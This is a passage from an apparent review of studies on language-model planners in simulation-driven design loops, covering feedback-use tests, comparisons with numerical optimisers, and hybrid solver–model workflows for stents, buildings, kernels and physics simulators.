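| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 86% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 80% |

All five models did worse without the results, which contradicts the claim that language models ignore them. But the models kept most of their advantage, except for Sonnet 4.6 on the Cell Painting task, which kept only about half.

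The results contained more information than the language models used. A small network that Edwards and colleagues trained on 1,349 earlier screens gained considerably more from seeing the hits than any of the language models did. In one screen, seeing the hits from the first 300 genes raised the number of hits in the network's next batch from 7 to 11.

### One decision at a time

*Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, October 2026) reports the most careful replay experiment. The planner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to adapt a neural operator, a network that predicts how a physical system evolves without running a slow solver. The network had learned one physical regime and had to work in another, such as a fluid with lower viscosity. For each of 20 trials, the planner chose 12 training settings, including the learning rate and the type of error to minimise.

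The planner's typical first proposal, made before it had received any score, was better than 91.7% of randomly chosen configurations. The planner also finished ahead of random search in all 36 runs, but its good start alone could explain that.

To test the use of feedback, the researchers replayed recorded decisions with the scores reassigned among the configurations tried so far. They measured how far the new proposal $a'$ was from the original $a$:

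$$d(a,a') = \frac{1}{12}\left(\sum_{\text{8 numeric}} |\bar a_j - \bar a'_j| + \sum_{\text{4 categorical}} \mathbf{1}[a_j \neq a'_j]\right).$$

The bars mean that each numeric setting is on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term counts 1 for each categorical setting that differs, so changing one such setting moves the proposal by $1/12$, or about 0.083.

Any edit to the prompt might change the proposal, so the researchers also replayed each decision with the same scores written in another notation, for example 1.29e-2 instead of 0.0129. Reassigning the scores moved the next proposal 0.085 further than this control did, a difference of about one categorical choice. The notation change altered more characters than the reassignment did, but it moved the proposal no more than the usual variation between answers.

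When the scores were reassigned, the planner mainly changed a few settings. It changed how many steps ahead the network was trained to predict in 50% of replays, against 14% when it answered the original prompt again. Its choice of optimiser barely changed. It therefore seems more likely that the planner was using the scores than that an unusual prompt had disrupted it. Chan and Mora Jimenez caution that the test doesn't show that the changes were sensible or that they improved the network.

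The researchers also replaced or removed the description of the physics before the first trial. Describing a different equation doubled the typical learning rate, from 0.0005 to 0.001, and had little effect on the other 11 settings. With no description, the planner still usually chose 0.0005. The good first proposals may therefore come more from general knowledge about training networks than from knowledge of the equation. The researchers didn't train networks with the proposals from this test, so they have no scores to check this explanation.

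### Where feedback made no detectable difference

The null result for proteins is the most striking because the planner was a strong recent model. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (November 2026), Zeng and Luo had Claude Opus 5 improve a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. The program started with 96 measured variants, as many as fit on one laboratory plate, and received 96 more in each of six rounds. After each round, the planner read a detailed report and could change the program's settings and the rule for choosing the next variants. The researchers simulated these rounds using existing data for 36 proteins.

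In one control, the planner made a single recommendation in the first round, and the program kept it to the end. This did as well as giving the planner repeated feedback. The correlation between predicted and true rankings was about 0.54 with one recommendation and 0.53 with feedback, and the score for finding the best variants was 0.39 in both cases. Replacing the detailed report with a single number also made almost no difference.

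This null result doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of repeated feedback on ranking runs from −0.028 to +0.007 (on a transformed correlation scale), so the effect could be a small benefit or a somewhat larger harm. Zeng and Luo also didn't test single recommendations in the set-up where the planner improved the rankings most, in which it could change the program's settings while the variants were picked at random.

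In software testing, a small effect of feedback can easily appear and disappear. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write tests that expose faulty programs. After each round, the feedback listed which faulty programs each test had caught. A placebo version kept the prompts, the number of rounds and the number of catches the same but assigned the catches to tests at random, so that only the content of the feedback differed.

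On the first 114 tasks, real feedback changed the share of faults caught by +0.13 percentage points for one model and −0.50 for the other. On 138 further tasks, the differences were +1.99 and +0.28. The interval around +1.99 just excludes zero, but the difference became −0.30 when Liang and colleagues compared equal numbers of usable tests. *FGSS-BO* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026), another study with an older small model, was similarly inconclusive. Shuffling the feedback to GPT-4o mini's record of hypotheses helped on one measure and hurt on another, and both effects could be due to chance.

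A controller can also score well by doing the same thing every time. In *When Does Feedback Help?*, Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju (2026) audited small trained networks (not language models) that design simulated voltage-clamp experiments, which apply voltage pulses to a cell and measure the current through its membrane. The networks outscored planning algorithms that assumed ideal equipment. But they applied the same two long pulses in all 1,200 runs, and hiding the measured current from them changed nothing.

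Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju then built a task in which the best second pulse depends on the current after the first, to check that their test could detect the use of feedback. The test did detect it, since new networks trained on this task chose the right second pulse and lost their advantage when the current was hidden. But the networks only tied with a standard Bayesian calculation, and a rule with one threshold (one pulse above 537.7 picoamperes, the other below) reproduced every choice they made in a fresh test. A planner can therefore use feedback and benefit from it even when a line of ordinary code could make the same choices.

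### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different generations of models. The clearest failures to use feedback involve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and small open models, and the same harness worked much better with Sonnet 4.6 than with Sonnet 4.5. Wainrib and colleagues infer that models learn from experimental feedback only above some capability threshold.

That is probably too simple, even for their own data. On one of the ten features, Sonnet 4.5 found 31.4 hits with true results and 21.1 without them, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. In the CRISPR screens, the weakest model gained as much from the results as the strongest, and the gain was about a third of what random choice would find. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any of these models, showed no detectable gain from repeated feedback on the protein task. A better model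 seems to help mainly by following instructions and acting on what it has read.

The task matters at least as much. With Sonnet 4.6 and the same harness, true results added 26.1 hits on one Cell Painting feature and 1.5 on another. A result is useful when it gives the planner information about candidates it hasn't tried. A hit on one member of a protein complex suggests that the others may be hits too, and one deflection is enough to fix the constant in the cube law. But knowing that two neighbours in a graph clash helps little in colouring the rest.

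Feedback also adds less when the model's prior knowledge is strong. The CRISPR prompts described the cells, the treatment and the purpose of the experiment, and the models found 2.3 to 4.4 times as many hits as random choice before seeing any results. The Cell Painting prompts named an image measurement, such as the average brightness of one stain in the nucleus. Biologists have written much less about such measurements, and prior knowledge alone improved on random choice by a factor of 1.9. This may be the main reason why feedback contributed half of the advantage in the Cell Painting study and a tenth to a fifth in the CRISPR study, although the prefix hints must have helped too.

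Noise is a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the Cell Painting study, each gene had a fixed label, so the feedback had very little noise. In the protein study, the planner judged its changes by a score that was calculated from at most a few hundred measurements and also depended on which variants were chosen. The only controlled comparison comes from the voltage-clamp networks, where doubling the measurement noise reduced the benefit of reacting to the first current by almost half.

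A planner also can't improve a design that is already nearly as good as it can be, as in the last rounds of the stent run. That limit doesn't explain the protein result. When Zeng and Luo later screened other settings for their program, they found ones that beat the default on 32 of the 36 proteins, by more than the planner had in any version of the loop. The CRISPR planners had even more room to improve, since the best of them found only about a quarter of the hits.

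## When does the loop beat a numerical optimiser?

A planner can learn from its results and still lose to a numerical optimiser given the same number of simulations. In the comparisons from 2026, planners mostly won when the problem had a familiar physical meaning and they could run at most a few dozen simulations. They mostly lost when researchers hid that meaning or when they could run hundreds of evaluations. Some of the comparisons were unequal, though, so the size of a planner's lead is often uncertain.

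### What a fair comparison needs

The loop and the optimiser should have the same evaluation budget, search space and starting point, and each should run several times, because chance affects both. Failed designs must also count towards the budget. In the stent study, Starostina and colleagues counted each design that failed to build or solve as one simulation, so that no method could gain by submitting broken designs. They also decided in advance what would count as a win. They set each limit as an absolute value, because two of the planner's early proposals had lengthened the stent, which lowers its percentage shortening without improving anything.

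The planner and the numerical optimiser rarely get the same information. The optimiser usually receives one score per candidate, while the planner may read parameter names, results for each part and a written guide. There is no need to withhold these from the planner, since the reason to use a language model is that it can use them. But an engineer can often give the optimiser some of the same knowledge, as with the logarithms in the beam example, and the planner might not beat an optimiser set up this way even if it beats one without that knowledge.

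### Searching with the meaning hidden

Redko and colleagues tested planners on problems where they had no domain knowledge to draw on. The prompt contained only the search limits, the past proposals and their losses (errors to minimise). Three models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each made 50 proposals per problem, and the table gives averages over the three. Coverage, a measure of how widely a method searched, is the size of a circle or ball that encloses all its proposals, relative to the whole search space.

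| Problems | Planner's wins against CMA-ES | Planner's coverage | CMA-ES's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, two variables | 82 of 100 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems, two hidden constants | 40 of 100 | 22% | 71% |
| Standard test functions, two variables | 26 of 48 | 26% | 37% |
| Standard test functions, five variables | 13 of 48 | 20% | 41% |

The planners searched greedily. When given ten random points with their losses, they always proposed a next point near the best of the ten. Telling them to act like a Bayesian optimiser didn't change this, and their written reasoning described following a gradient downhill.

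Greedy search works well on the random formulas, where the loss was the absolute value of a formula $F(x,y)$. If $F$ changes sign, the loss is zero along an entire curve, so many downhill paths lead to a good answer. In the physical problems, the planner had to recover two constants of a system such as a spring, a pendulum or an electrical circuit. Good values lie in one small region, and a planner that starts refining in the wrong place may never reach it.

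More trials didn't help DeepSeek-V3.2 against CMA-ES. It beat CMA-ES on 12 of the 48 five-variable problems with 50 trials, but on only 5 with 100. Redko and colleagues also used a tree search to force the model to explore. The search covered most of the space but did no better than the plain planner, because it rarely refined the promising regions it found. They note that this is partly due to their choice of settings.

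### A common and a rare programming language

Redko and colleagues also had models write *kernels*, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. The models wrote them in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used language, and in TVM IR, the internal language of the TVM compiler, which is much rarer in public code. After each attempt, a second model call used the errors or timings to generate instructions for the next attempt, for up to five iterations.

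Between the first and fifth iterations, the share of correct kernels rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model, difficulty and input size for CUDA, but fell in all 12 for TVM IR. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the harder kernels at their original sizes, for example, the share rose from 43% to 73% in CUDA and fell from 44% to 35% in TVM IR.

The researchers conclude that iteration helps only where the model is proficient in the language. That is plausible, but the design of the loop probably contributed. The TVM task started from a working program, and the adviser's feedback on any correct kernel was to make it faster. Each iteration could therefore break a working kernel, and the percentages describe the latest attempt rather than the best one. Some TVM kernels became faster during the loop. A harness that restores the last good version, as the energy loop does, would have kept those speedups without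 losing working kernels.

MetaSchedule, TVM's tuner, is a numerical method that mutates kernels, predicts their speed with a statistical model and times the most promising ones on the hardware. At the benchmark's original input sizes, it did about as well as the language models. At much smaller sizes, which are rarer in practice, it beat them on 65 to 71% of kernels.

A separate test with CUDA kernels suggests why. The models used almost the same settings whatever input size the prompt specified. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Such fixed choices made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they would have been with the best setting for their input size. The models' prior knowledge was a handicap here because they applied settings that usually work to input sizes those settings didn't suit.

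### Four values, 26 values and 1,650

Starostina and colleagues compared planners with optimisers on two smaller problems besides the stent. The percentages are each method's reduction in peak strain or stress.

| | Single crown | Plate with a hole | Stent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the planner could set | 4 | Up to 26 | About 1,650 |
| New designs allowed | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 8.6–15.4% | 27%, with two values | Not run |
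| Tosca | Not run | 36% | 10% |
| Planner, full sessions | 10.1–22.3% | 27–47% | 32% |

The crown is a flat model of one bend of a stent. Three of its four parameters set widths, and the fourth shifts the tip. Five runs of Bayesian optimisation gave a median improvement of 10.2%. Nine planner sessions used all 12 simulations, and each roughly matched or beat that median. The best sessions of four language models reached 19 to 22%.

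The planners did not win reliably. The researchers had decided beforehand that a model would have to beat the median Bayesian run in at least two of three sessions, and only Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Another ten sessions stopped early, mostly because they reached their spending limit, and improved the crown by 6.2% at most. The planners' advantage was larger when the researchers removed the small tolerances on the limits. Without the tolerances, Kimi's best design still improved the crown by 19.3%, compared with 5.1% for the best numerical method.

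GPT-6 Astra's session shows how a planner can beat a numerical optimiser on such a small problem. A stronger taper lowers the strain, but it also makes the crown spring back further, which reduces the opening. The planner tested the same widths with three positions of the tip and found that moving the tip inward restored the opening while adding little strain. It then used the extra opening to taper the crown more strongly. Bayesian optimisation found this kind of design in one of its five runs. It received only the scores, whereas the planner also received the location of the strain along the crown.

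The plate is an example that ships with Tosca, so it should suit Tosca well. Two separate loads pull on the plate, and the task is to reshape the hole to lower the peak stress at its edge. The planner could set the hole's two half-widths and add up to eight smooth bumps to its edge. Four models ran three times each, and nine of the 12 runs beat Tosca. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with reductions of 46 to 47% in all three runs.

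Tosca worked on its own coarse mesh, which underestimated the peak stress of its best design by 13% relative to the finer mesh that decided the result. When planners had to use an equally coarse mesh, seven of ten runs still beat Tosca. The comparison with Bayesian optimisation is much weaker, because the optimiser could change only the two half-widths and so could find nothing better than an ellipse. Nobody ran it on all 26 values. Each simulation also took less than a second, so an engineer could run thousands instead of 15.

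Starostina and colleagues point out that the three problems differ in much more than their number of values. The pattern still makes sense, because with four values and 12 simulations an optimiser can learn roughly what each value does. When there are 26 or more values, someone has to choose a few for it to vary, and it can't find any design that requires changing the others.

### Buildings, tumours and galaxies

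Three other loops tuned simulators whose parameters have names that a language model can recognise.

| Simulator | Values | Planner's evaluations | Optimisers' evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building energy | 25 | 18 to 27.5 | 192 for an evolution strategy, in half its runs; TPE never succeeded in 300 |
| Anal cancer | 10 | 16 | 110 for BAxUS, 486 for Nelder–Mead |
| Cosmology | 12 | 8.5 | 17.5 for Bayesian optimisation |

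The energy and cosmology numbers are medians for reaching a set target. The cancer numbers are the total evaluations each method used, so their ratio isn't a measured speed-up.

The energy study has the best-designed baseline. Buonanno and colleagues built an evolution strategy that has the same starting design as the planner, the same rule for keeping or rejecting changes and the same limit of one to three changed settings at a time, but picks its changes at random. The planner's advantage must therefore come from choosing better changes. Three Claude models ran ten times each, and 28 of the 30 runs reached the target, a cost within 1% of the cheapest design that any method found. The other two ended with an oversized heat pump because the planner never retested a wrong conclusion it had drawn early on.

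Claude Opus 5.5 was also tested as the planner without its file of prices and efficiencies. It still reached the target in eight of ten runs, compared with all ten when it had the file, and needed about as many simulations. The simulator's cost breakdown contained most of the same information, so the planner could work it out from the results.

This problem suits a planner with general engineering sense. The best design has the largest solar field and battery allowed and the most efficient version of every component, because the cost model doesn't make efficient components more expensive. An engineer would set every efficiency to its maximum at the start, while a random search has to discover each one. TPE also used evaluations on designs with no heat source, which the planner's harness would have blocked without using an evaluation. The planner's main advantage was that it reached a good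 design quickly and in nearly every run, but its best design cost only 0.23% less than the evolution strategy's best, and a simulation takes only about seven seconds.

The cancer loop in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* adjusts the probability that a pre-cancerous lesion regresses in each of ten age groups. The paper compares the planner, which receives the error for every age group, with two optimisers that receive only the total error. These are BAxUS, a version of Bayesian optimisation for problems with many variables, and Nelder–Mead, an older method that moves a small cluster of points towards lower error. Over ten runs, the planner's median error was about 27 times lower than that of BAxUS.

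However, those fits were medically implausible, because the probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups. When the researchers required that the probabilities never rise with age, the planner and BAxUS performed about equally well. The planner still used only 16 evaluations, and it received the new rule as plain text in its prompt, while BAxUS needed an additional statistical model for it. But the planner took four to seven times as long, because this simulator is fast and the language model, running on a local workstation, was slow. It would save time only with a slower simulator or faster model calls.

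For cosmology, Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, tuned a simulation of dark matter, gas, stars and black holes. Each run had to reproduce the clustering of matter in a reference simulation with hidden parameters. The score was

$$\tilde\chi^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(P_i^{\text{sim}} - P_i^{\text{target}})^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $P_i$ measures how strongly matter clusters at the $i$-th of $n$ length scales, and $\sigma_i$ is the statistical noise at that scale. The search ended when the score fell below 1, which means that the remaining mismatch was no larger than the noise. Over 20 runs, the planner needed about half as many simulations as Bayesian optimisation.

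But the planner had a lot of help, none of which the Bayesian optimiser received. It could read the simulator's source code and a guide with the kind of advice an experienced scientist would give. It could also run an approximate simulator without using up its budget. The guide recommended leaving one parameter alone and using another as the main control, and the planner typically changed only two to five of the 12. The Bayesian optimiser might have caught up if it had been given a list of the five most useful parameters. Tirapongprasert and Ho plan to test which kinds of help matter.

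### Values that have to move together

In most of these wins, the planner changed several related values at once. The energy planner enlarged a solar field together with its inverter, and the stent planner added metal in one place while removing it in another. Such changes may help only in combination. For example, a larger solar field is of little use if the inverter can't handle its output.

A random search rarely makes the right combination. If it changes two of 25 settings at a time, it picks a particular pair once in 300 tries on average, and it still has to choose suitable amounts. CMA-ES can learn which values should move together, but it has to estimate this from results. For $d$ values, its covariance matrix contains

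$$\frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

separate numbers. That is 10 for the crown's four values and 351 for the plate's 26, far more than 14 simulations can determine. A planner that knows what an inverter does can make the combined change on its first try.

The loop beats a numerical optimiser only if the planner's knowledge is correct for the task. The kernel settings also had to fit together, but the combination the models usually chose was wrong for small inputs, and MetaSchedule did better. No study has varied the planner's knowledge, the number of values and the budget independently, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

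### Early leads that fade

Prior knowledge helps most at the start. Ruo-Qian Wang studied how long the advantage lasts in *When is a large language model a good calibration agent?* (2026). Starostina and colleagues report that prompts with physical labels gave the language model a strong early lead in calibrating engineering simulators, but that the lead varied widely between runs and disappeared by about 15 evaluations.

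The stent planner kept improving over its 15 simulations. Starostina and colleagues think this is because a design with so many values always leaves another informed change to try. That may be right, but the evidence is a single clean run, and most of that run's gain came early.

With hundreds of evaluations, even familiar names may not be enough. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned 14 named settings for training a small language model, such as its depth and learning rates. Each method had 24 hours on a graphics processor, enough for about 300 trials or more, and ran three times. The score is the trained model's prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better:

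| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 |
| Planner, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Planner, editing the training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |

The planner that chose the 14 settings hardly improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. Its average step was a tenth as long as CMA-ES's, the same greedy behaviour that Redko and colleagues found with the names hidden. The planner was Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, with its reasoning mode switched off, so this is a weak test of current models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 by editing the code, about level with TPE. That comparison isn't entirely equal, because code editing opens up a much larger search space than the 14 settings.

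Results from physics are similar. In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026), language models designed particle detectors from the task's constraints and summaries of earlier high-scoring designs. Reinforcement learning, which improves a design policy through repeated trial and error, produced better final designs with the same simulators and scoring.

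### Giving the optimiser a head start

If the planner is strongest early and the optimiser later, it makes sense to combine them. The simplest way is a *warm start*, in which the planner proposes the first candidates and the optimiser continues from there. This worked best in Wang's calibration study. The stent researchers similarly gave Tosca the fix that the planner had found quickly, although the planner alone eventually did better.

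*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) uses a language model for the same reason in chip manufacturing. The simulator predicts the depth and wall angle of trenches etched into silicon. A statistical model uses past simulations to suggest which parameters to try next, but it is unreliable while there are only a few, so the language model uses the current errors to propose additional candidates.

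The planner can also stay involved throughout the search. Ferreira and colleagues built a hybrid called Centaur, which works like this:

1. CMA-ES proposes a candidate.
2. On 30% of trials, the language model sees this proposal, along with the centre, size and shape of CMA-ES's search distribution, the five best candidates and the last 20 trials. It can replace the proposal with its own.
3. The harness evaluates the candidate, and CMA-ES updates its distribution with the result, whichever of the two proposed it.

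With Qwen3.5-27B, Centaur scored 0.9763 on the training task (lower is better), ahead of CMA-ES alone (0.9785) and slightly ahead of TPE (0.9768). The lead over TPE is much smaller than the variation between TPE's three runs, so it could easily be chance. With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur scored 0.9739, a more convincing lead. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 0.9767, so a stronger model doesn't always help.

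Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gain to combining domain knowledge with systematic search. But a version of Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters did almost as well, at 0.9766, as the one with 27 billion, and it presumably knows far less about training networks. The language model may be helping simply by testing more points close to the best results so far. On Redko and colleagues' physical problems, where the prompt didn't identify the system, the plain planner won 40 of 100 comparisons against CMA-ES but only 33 against Centaur. This is indirect evidence that Centaur can improve on CMA-ES without domain knowledge. Replacing Centaur's language model with a simple rule, such as "try a small step from the best point", would show how much of the gain comes from knowledge.

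## Which decisions should the model make, and which should a solver make?

In a hybrid like Centaur, the planner and the optimiser share one numerical search. They can also divide the work by type of decision. A design loop has to choose a layout, set the sizes within it, decide which step comes next and judge whether the result passes. Ordinary software should judge the result, and it should usually set any number that a simple search can find. Language models seem more useful for choosing layouts, although programs can do some of that too. Whether the model should also decide which step comes next depends on how capable it is.

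The beam example shows how decisions about size and layout differ. If there is room for a depth of only 30 mm, no permitted depth keeps the deflection below 5 mm. Someone has to add a support or shorten the beam, and a search over depths alone can't find either change.

### What resizing can't repair

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the structural design loop that returns messages such as "deflection exceeds the limit by 21%". The loop handles beams, trusses and frames. The planner changes the members' sections or materials after each report, for up to ten rounds. If a design passes but scores poorly on safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability, the planner proposes three variants and the harness keeps the best.

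| Structure | Cases | Compliant without the loop | Compliant with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

The loop also used 5.8% less material, because it trimmed members that the first proposals had made too large.

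About six of the 440 closed-loop runs failed, all of them on frames. Luo and colleagues trace these failures to the initial layout, which the planner could not change. The planner could resize the members, but the forces still followed the same poor path through the frame. The harness marked these designs as failed and listed the limits they still broke.

The study shows that checking and resizing work, but not that a language model should do the resizing. It doesn't compare the model with a simple program that enlarges whichever member fails, which might do just as well for a beam or a truss. Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not detectably change compliance, though that test covered only five cases.

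### A search for the columns, a model for the layout

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, gave the resizing to a program and the layout to the language model. Their buildings are concrete frames that may also have cores (stiff shafts, often around lifts and stairs) and shear walls, which resist sideways forces. The loop works like this:

1. The model reads a text brief, sketch or photograph and decides whether the building should start with a core, a shear wall or neither.
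2. A search program simulates this layout with the thickest allowed columns, 2.5 m on each side. If even these fail, it goes to step 4.
3. If they pass, the program finds the thinnest columns that also pass by repeatedly halving the range. It simulates the result once more to confirm it, and the loop ends.
4. The harness tells the model which limits the building broke. The model picks one change, such as adding a core or a wall, moving the core, or using a stronger grade of concrete, and the program returns to step 2.

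The loop allows three such changes and 15 simulations. If it runs out of either, it reports that it found no valid design.

For each limit $j$, the simulator returns a margin

$$\rho_j = s_j\,\frac{\text{lim}_j - q_j}{|\text{lim}_j|},$$

where $q_j$ is the simulated value, $\text{lim}_j$ is the limit, and $s_j$ is 1 for an upper limit and −1 for a lower one. A building passes if its worst margin, $V = \min_j \rho_j$, is at least zero. The program looks for the smallest column side $b$ with $V(b) \ge 0$. There are 45 possible sides, in steps of 50 mm, so halving the range needs at most six simulations ($2^6 = 64$). The beam example used the same method when the verifier returned only "pass" or "fail".

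Halving works if thickening the columns never reduces the worst margin. If that assumption fails, the confirming simulation still ensures that every accepted design meets the limits. But the program could miss a good design if thin columns pass and the thickest ones don't.

### Which buildings need a new layout?

The benchmark contains 3,577 buildings, drawn from synthetic designs, published descriptions and real sites, with building codes from six countries and regions. To sort them, Jiang and colleagues ran an exhaustive search without a language model on 3,216 of the buildings. The search solved 1,836 by resizing alone and 345 by adding cores or walls, and failed on the other 1,035. So about 84% of the buildings it solved needed no change of layout.

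The main results cover 130 of the 345 buildings that did need one, with three attempts at each. Jiang and colleagues compared their loop with four general coding agents, which had the same language models, simulator and budget but chose the sizes themselves and decided when to stop. Claude Code was the strongest of the four with three of the four models:

| Language model | Met the loop's limits: divided loop | Met the loop's limits: Claude Code | Passed every check: divided loop | Passed every check: Claude Code |
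|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 83.8% | 35.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4% | 56.2% | 23.6% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9% | 86.9% | 27.2% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 54.1% | 28.2% | 18.2% |

The last two columns include three checks that the search did not use. For the earthquake check, the harness picks one of 44 recordings, scales it to the site and simulates how far neighbouring floors move relative to each other. For the wind check, it applies three ten-minute wind records and, in buildings over 150 m, checks that the acceleration at the top stays within a limit. These two checks use the same structural model as the loop, so they can't reveal errors in that model. The third check applies a rule from the Chinese codes that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth.

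With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 67% of the designs that met the loop's limits also passed the earthquake check and 77% passed the wind check, but only 51% passed the beam rule. Much of this is explained by how the loop divides the work between the program and the model. The program tries columns up to 2.5 m thick before the model can change the layout, and in these buildings the beams grow deeper as the columns grow thicker. Many designs therefore met the loop's limits with very thick columns when a different layout would have been better.

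Jiang and colleagues then built the beam rule into the search, which capped column size and made beams shallower where necessary. The share of designs that met the loop's limits fell from 91.3% to 61.5%, but the share that passed every check rose from 35.6% to 45.4%, and the designs used 10% less concrete. A solver needs realistic bounds because it may otherwise compensate for a poor layout by making members larger.

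### How much does the model add to the layout?

We can't conclude from the 130 buildings that a language model is necessary, because the exhaustive search had already solved all of them. The search was allowed up to 45 simulations at each of three stages, while the loop was allowed 15 in total. The language model may well save simulations by choosing a sensible layout early, but nobody ran a search without one on these buildings with a limit of 15 simulations.

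On a separate set of 59 buildings that a search over sizes can solve, the loop and the exhaustive search both solved 98.3%. The loop used 56% of its budget on average, compared with 98 to 100% for the other methods. This is probably mostly because of the halving, which needs at most nine of the 15 simulations with or without a language model. The loop's designs also passed the wind check much more often (72%, against 19 to 31%), although they used 5.7% more concrete than the exhaustive search's designs. The model's initial choice of cores and walls could explain the better wind results, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

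Numerical methods can also find a layout. In *topology optimisation*, they start with a block of space, the loads and the supports, and work out which parts of the block should be solid. *TO-Master* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that calculation to a conventional optimiser. Its language model turns a written request into a finite-element model, checks the mesh and supports, and starts the optimiser.

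*Agent4FreeFem* (Cui, Gong and Zhu, 2026) lets the model write and repair the solver code as well, but doesn't let it change the problem definition. Otherwise, the model could get rid of an error by solving an easier problem. Every test case ran successfully within its repair limit.

Both systems suit problems in which a person can already state the loads, the supports and the goal. Proposing a mechanism or picking a type of component is a less well-defined task, and a planner's general knowledge is harder to replace there. A solver can also take over from the model partway through, as when Tosca refined the planner's quick fix for the stent.

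### Replacing only the verdict

Jiang and colleagues also tested using a language model as the judge of whether a building passes. They kept the rest of the loop the same and ran it three times on each of 60 buildings, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planner. The judge read the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but no simulation results.

| Source of the verdict | Designs accepted | Designs that really passed | Share of acceptances that were wrong |
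|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0% |
| The planner's own model | 49.4% | 20.6% | 58.4% |
| A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 17.2% | 56.9% |

The simulator has a perfect record by definition, because the same check decides whether a design really passed. In the other two rows, the stronger judge was wrong almost as often as the weaker one, and about 45% of the evaluations went to misdirected repairs with either judge.

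Jiang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on who makes the final decision. But their judge experiment changed who made that decision and also withheld the simulator's numbers from the judge. The coding agents in the main comparison also decided what to submit, but they could run the simulator. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 74 to 84% of their answers met the loop's limits. Most of the judge experiment's loss of reliability therefore probably came from the missing simulation results.

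Code should still decide whether a result meets the limit. Once the simulator has calculated a deflection, a line of code can compare it with the limit, and a model can get even this comparison wrong. In one heat-flow task in *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the error had to be below 0.0003. The model reached 0.000307, said this met the limit and stopped.

### Finding a single number

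The same run shows why a model is often a poor choice for tuning one number. The task was to find the widest grid spacing that kept the simulation accurate enough, since a finer grid takes more computation. A spacing of 0.01 would have worked. The model got down to 0.025 in four attempts and then tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248. Halving the spacing again would have brought it to 0.0125, most of the way to 0.01.

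Cao and colleagues tested models on settings like this in 11 physics simulators. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations instead of simulations, because a fine simulation can require far more computation than a coarse one. In the heat-flow task, reducing the spacing from 0.1 to 0.025 made a single run take 178 times as many operations.

With up to ten attempts, the language models succeeded on 66 to 81% of tasks and used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a brute-force scan from coarse to fine. On the settings where accuracy and computation rise together, which make up most of the benchmark, the scan succeeded on 93.5% of tasks. Repeatedly halving the range succeeded on 97.8%, with 8% more computation than the scan.

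The researchers also tried having the model choose the starting value and the scan do the rest. The success rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than when the model made the adjustments itself, but the search took nearly twice as much computation as a plain scan. The paper's table for this test implies an even larger overhead. The models tended to start with much finer settings than necessary. In one gas-flow task, the model chose a time-step setting of 0.10 when 0.50 would have been enough, which made the search take about 14 times as much computation.

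A plain scan avoids this by running the simulations that need the least compute first. A scan that starts too fine can stop almost at once, but by then it has run a simulation that needs a lot of compute. Warm starts are therefore riskier when the compute a simulation needs depends on the candidate. The models in this test were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may guess better. But they have little room to improve on halving when there is only one number to find and the result changes steadily with it.

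### Who should run the workflow?

The loop for buildings follows a fixed script, and the model only answers questions at set points in it. The alternative is to let the model decide what to do next. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, compared the two approaches in nanophotonics, the design of structures that control light with features about the size of its wavelength. The 52 tasks came from past laboratory projects, published papers and open-ended design goals. Each run was limited to five design rounds and one hour.

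In the *fixed workflow*, the model fills in a structured description of the device, and software checks and simulates it. The *structured agent* can plan its own steps, keep notes and inspect files, but it has to use the same description for every simulation. The *coding agent* writes and runs its own simulation code. The table shows how many tasks each one solved:

| Tasks solved out of 52 | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
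|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 21 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 34 | 35 | 36 |
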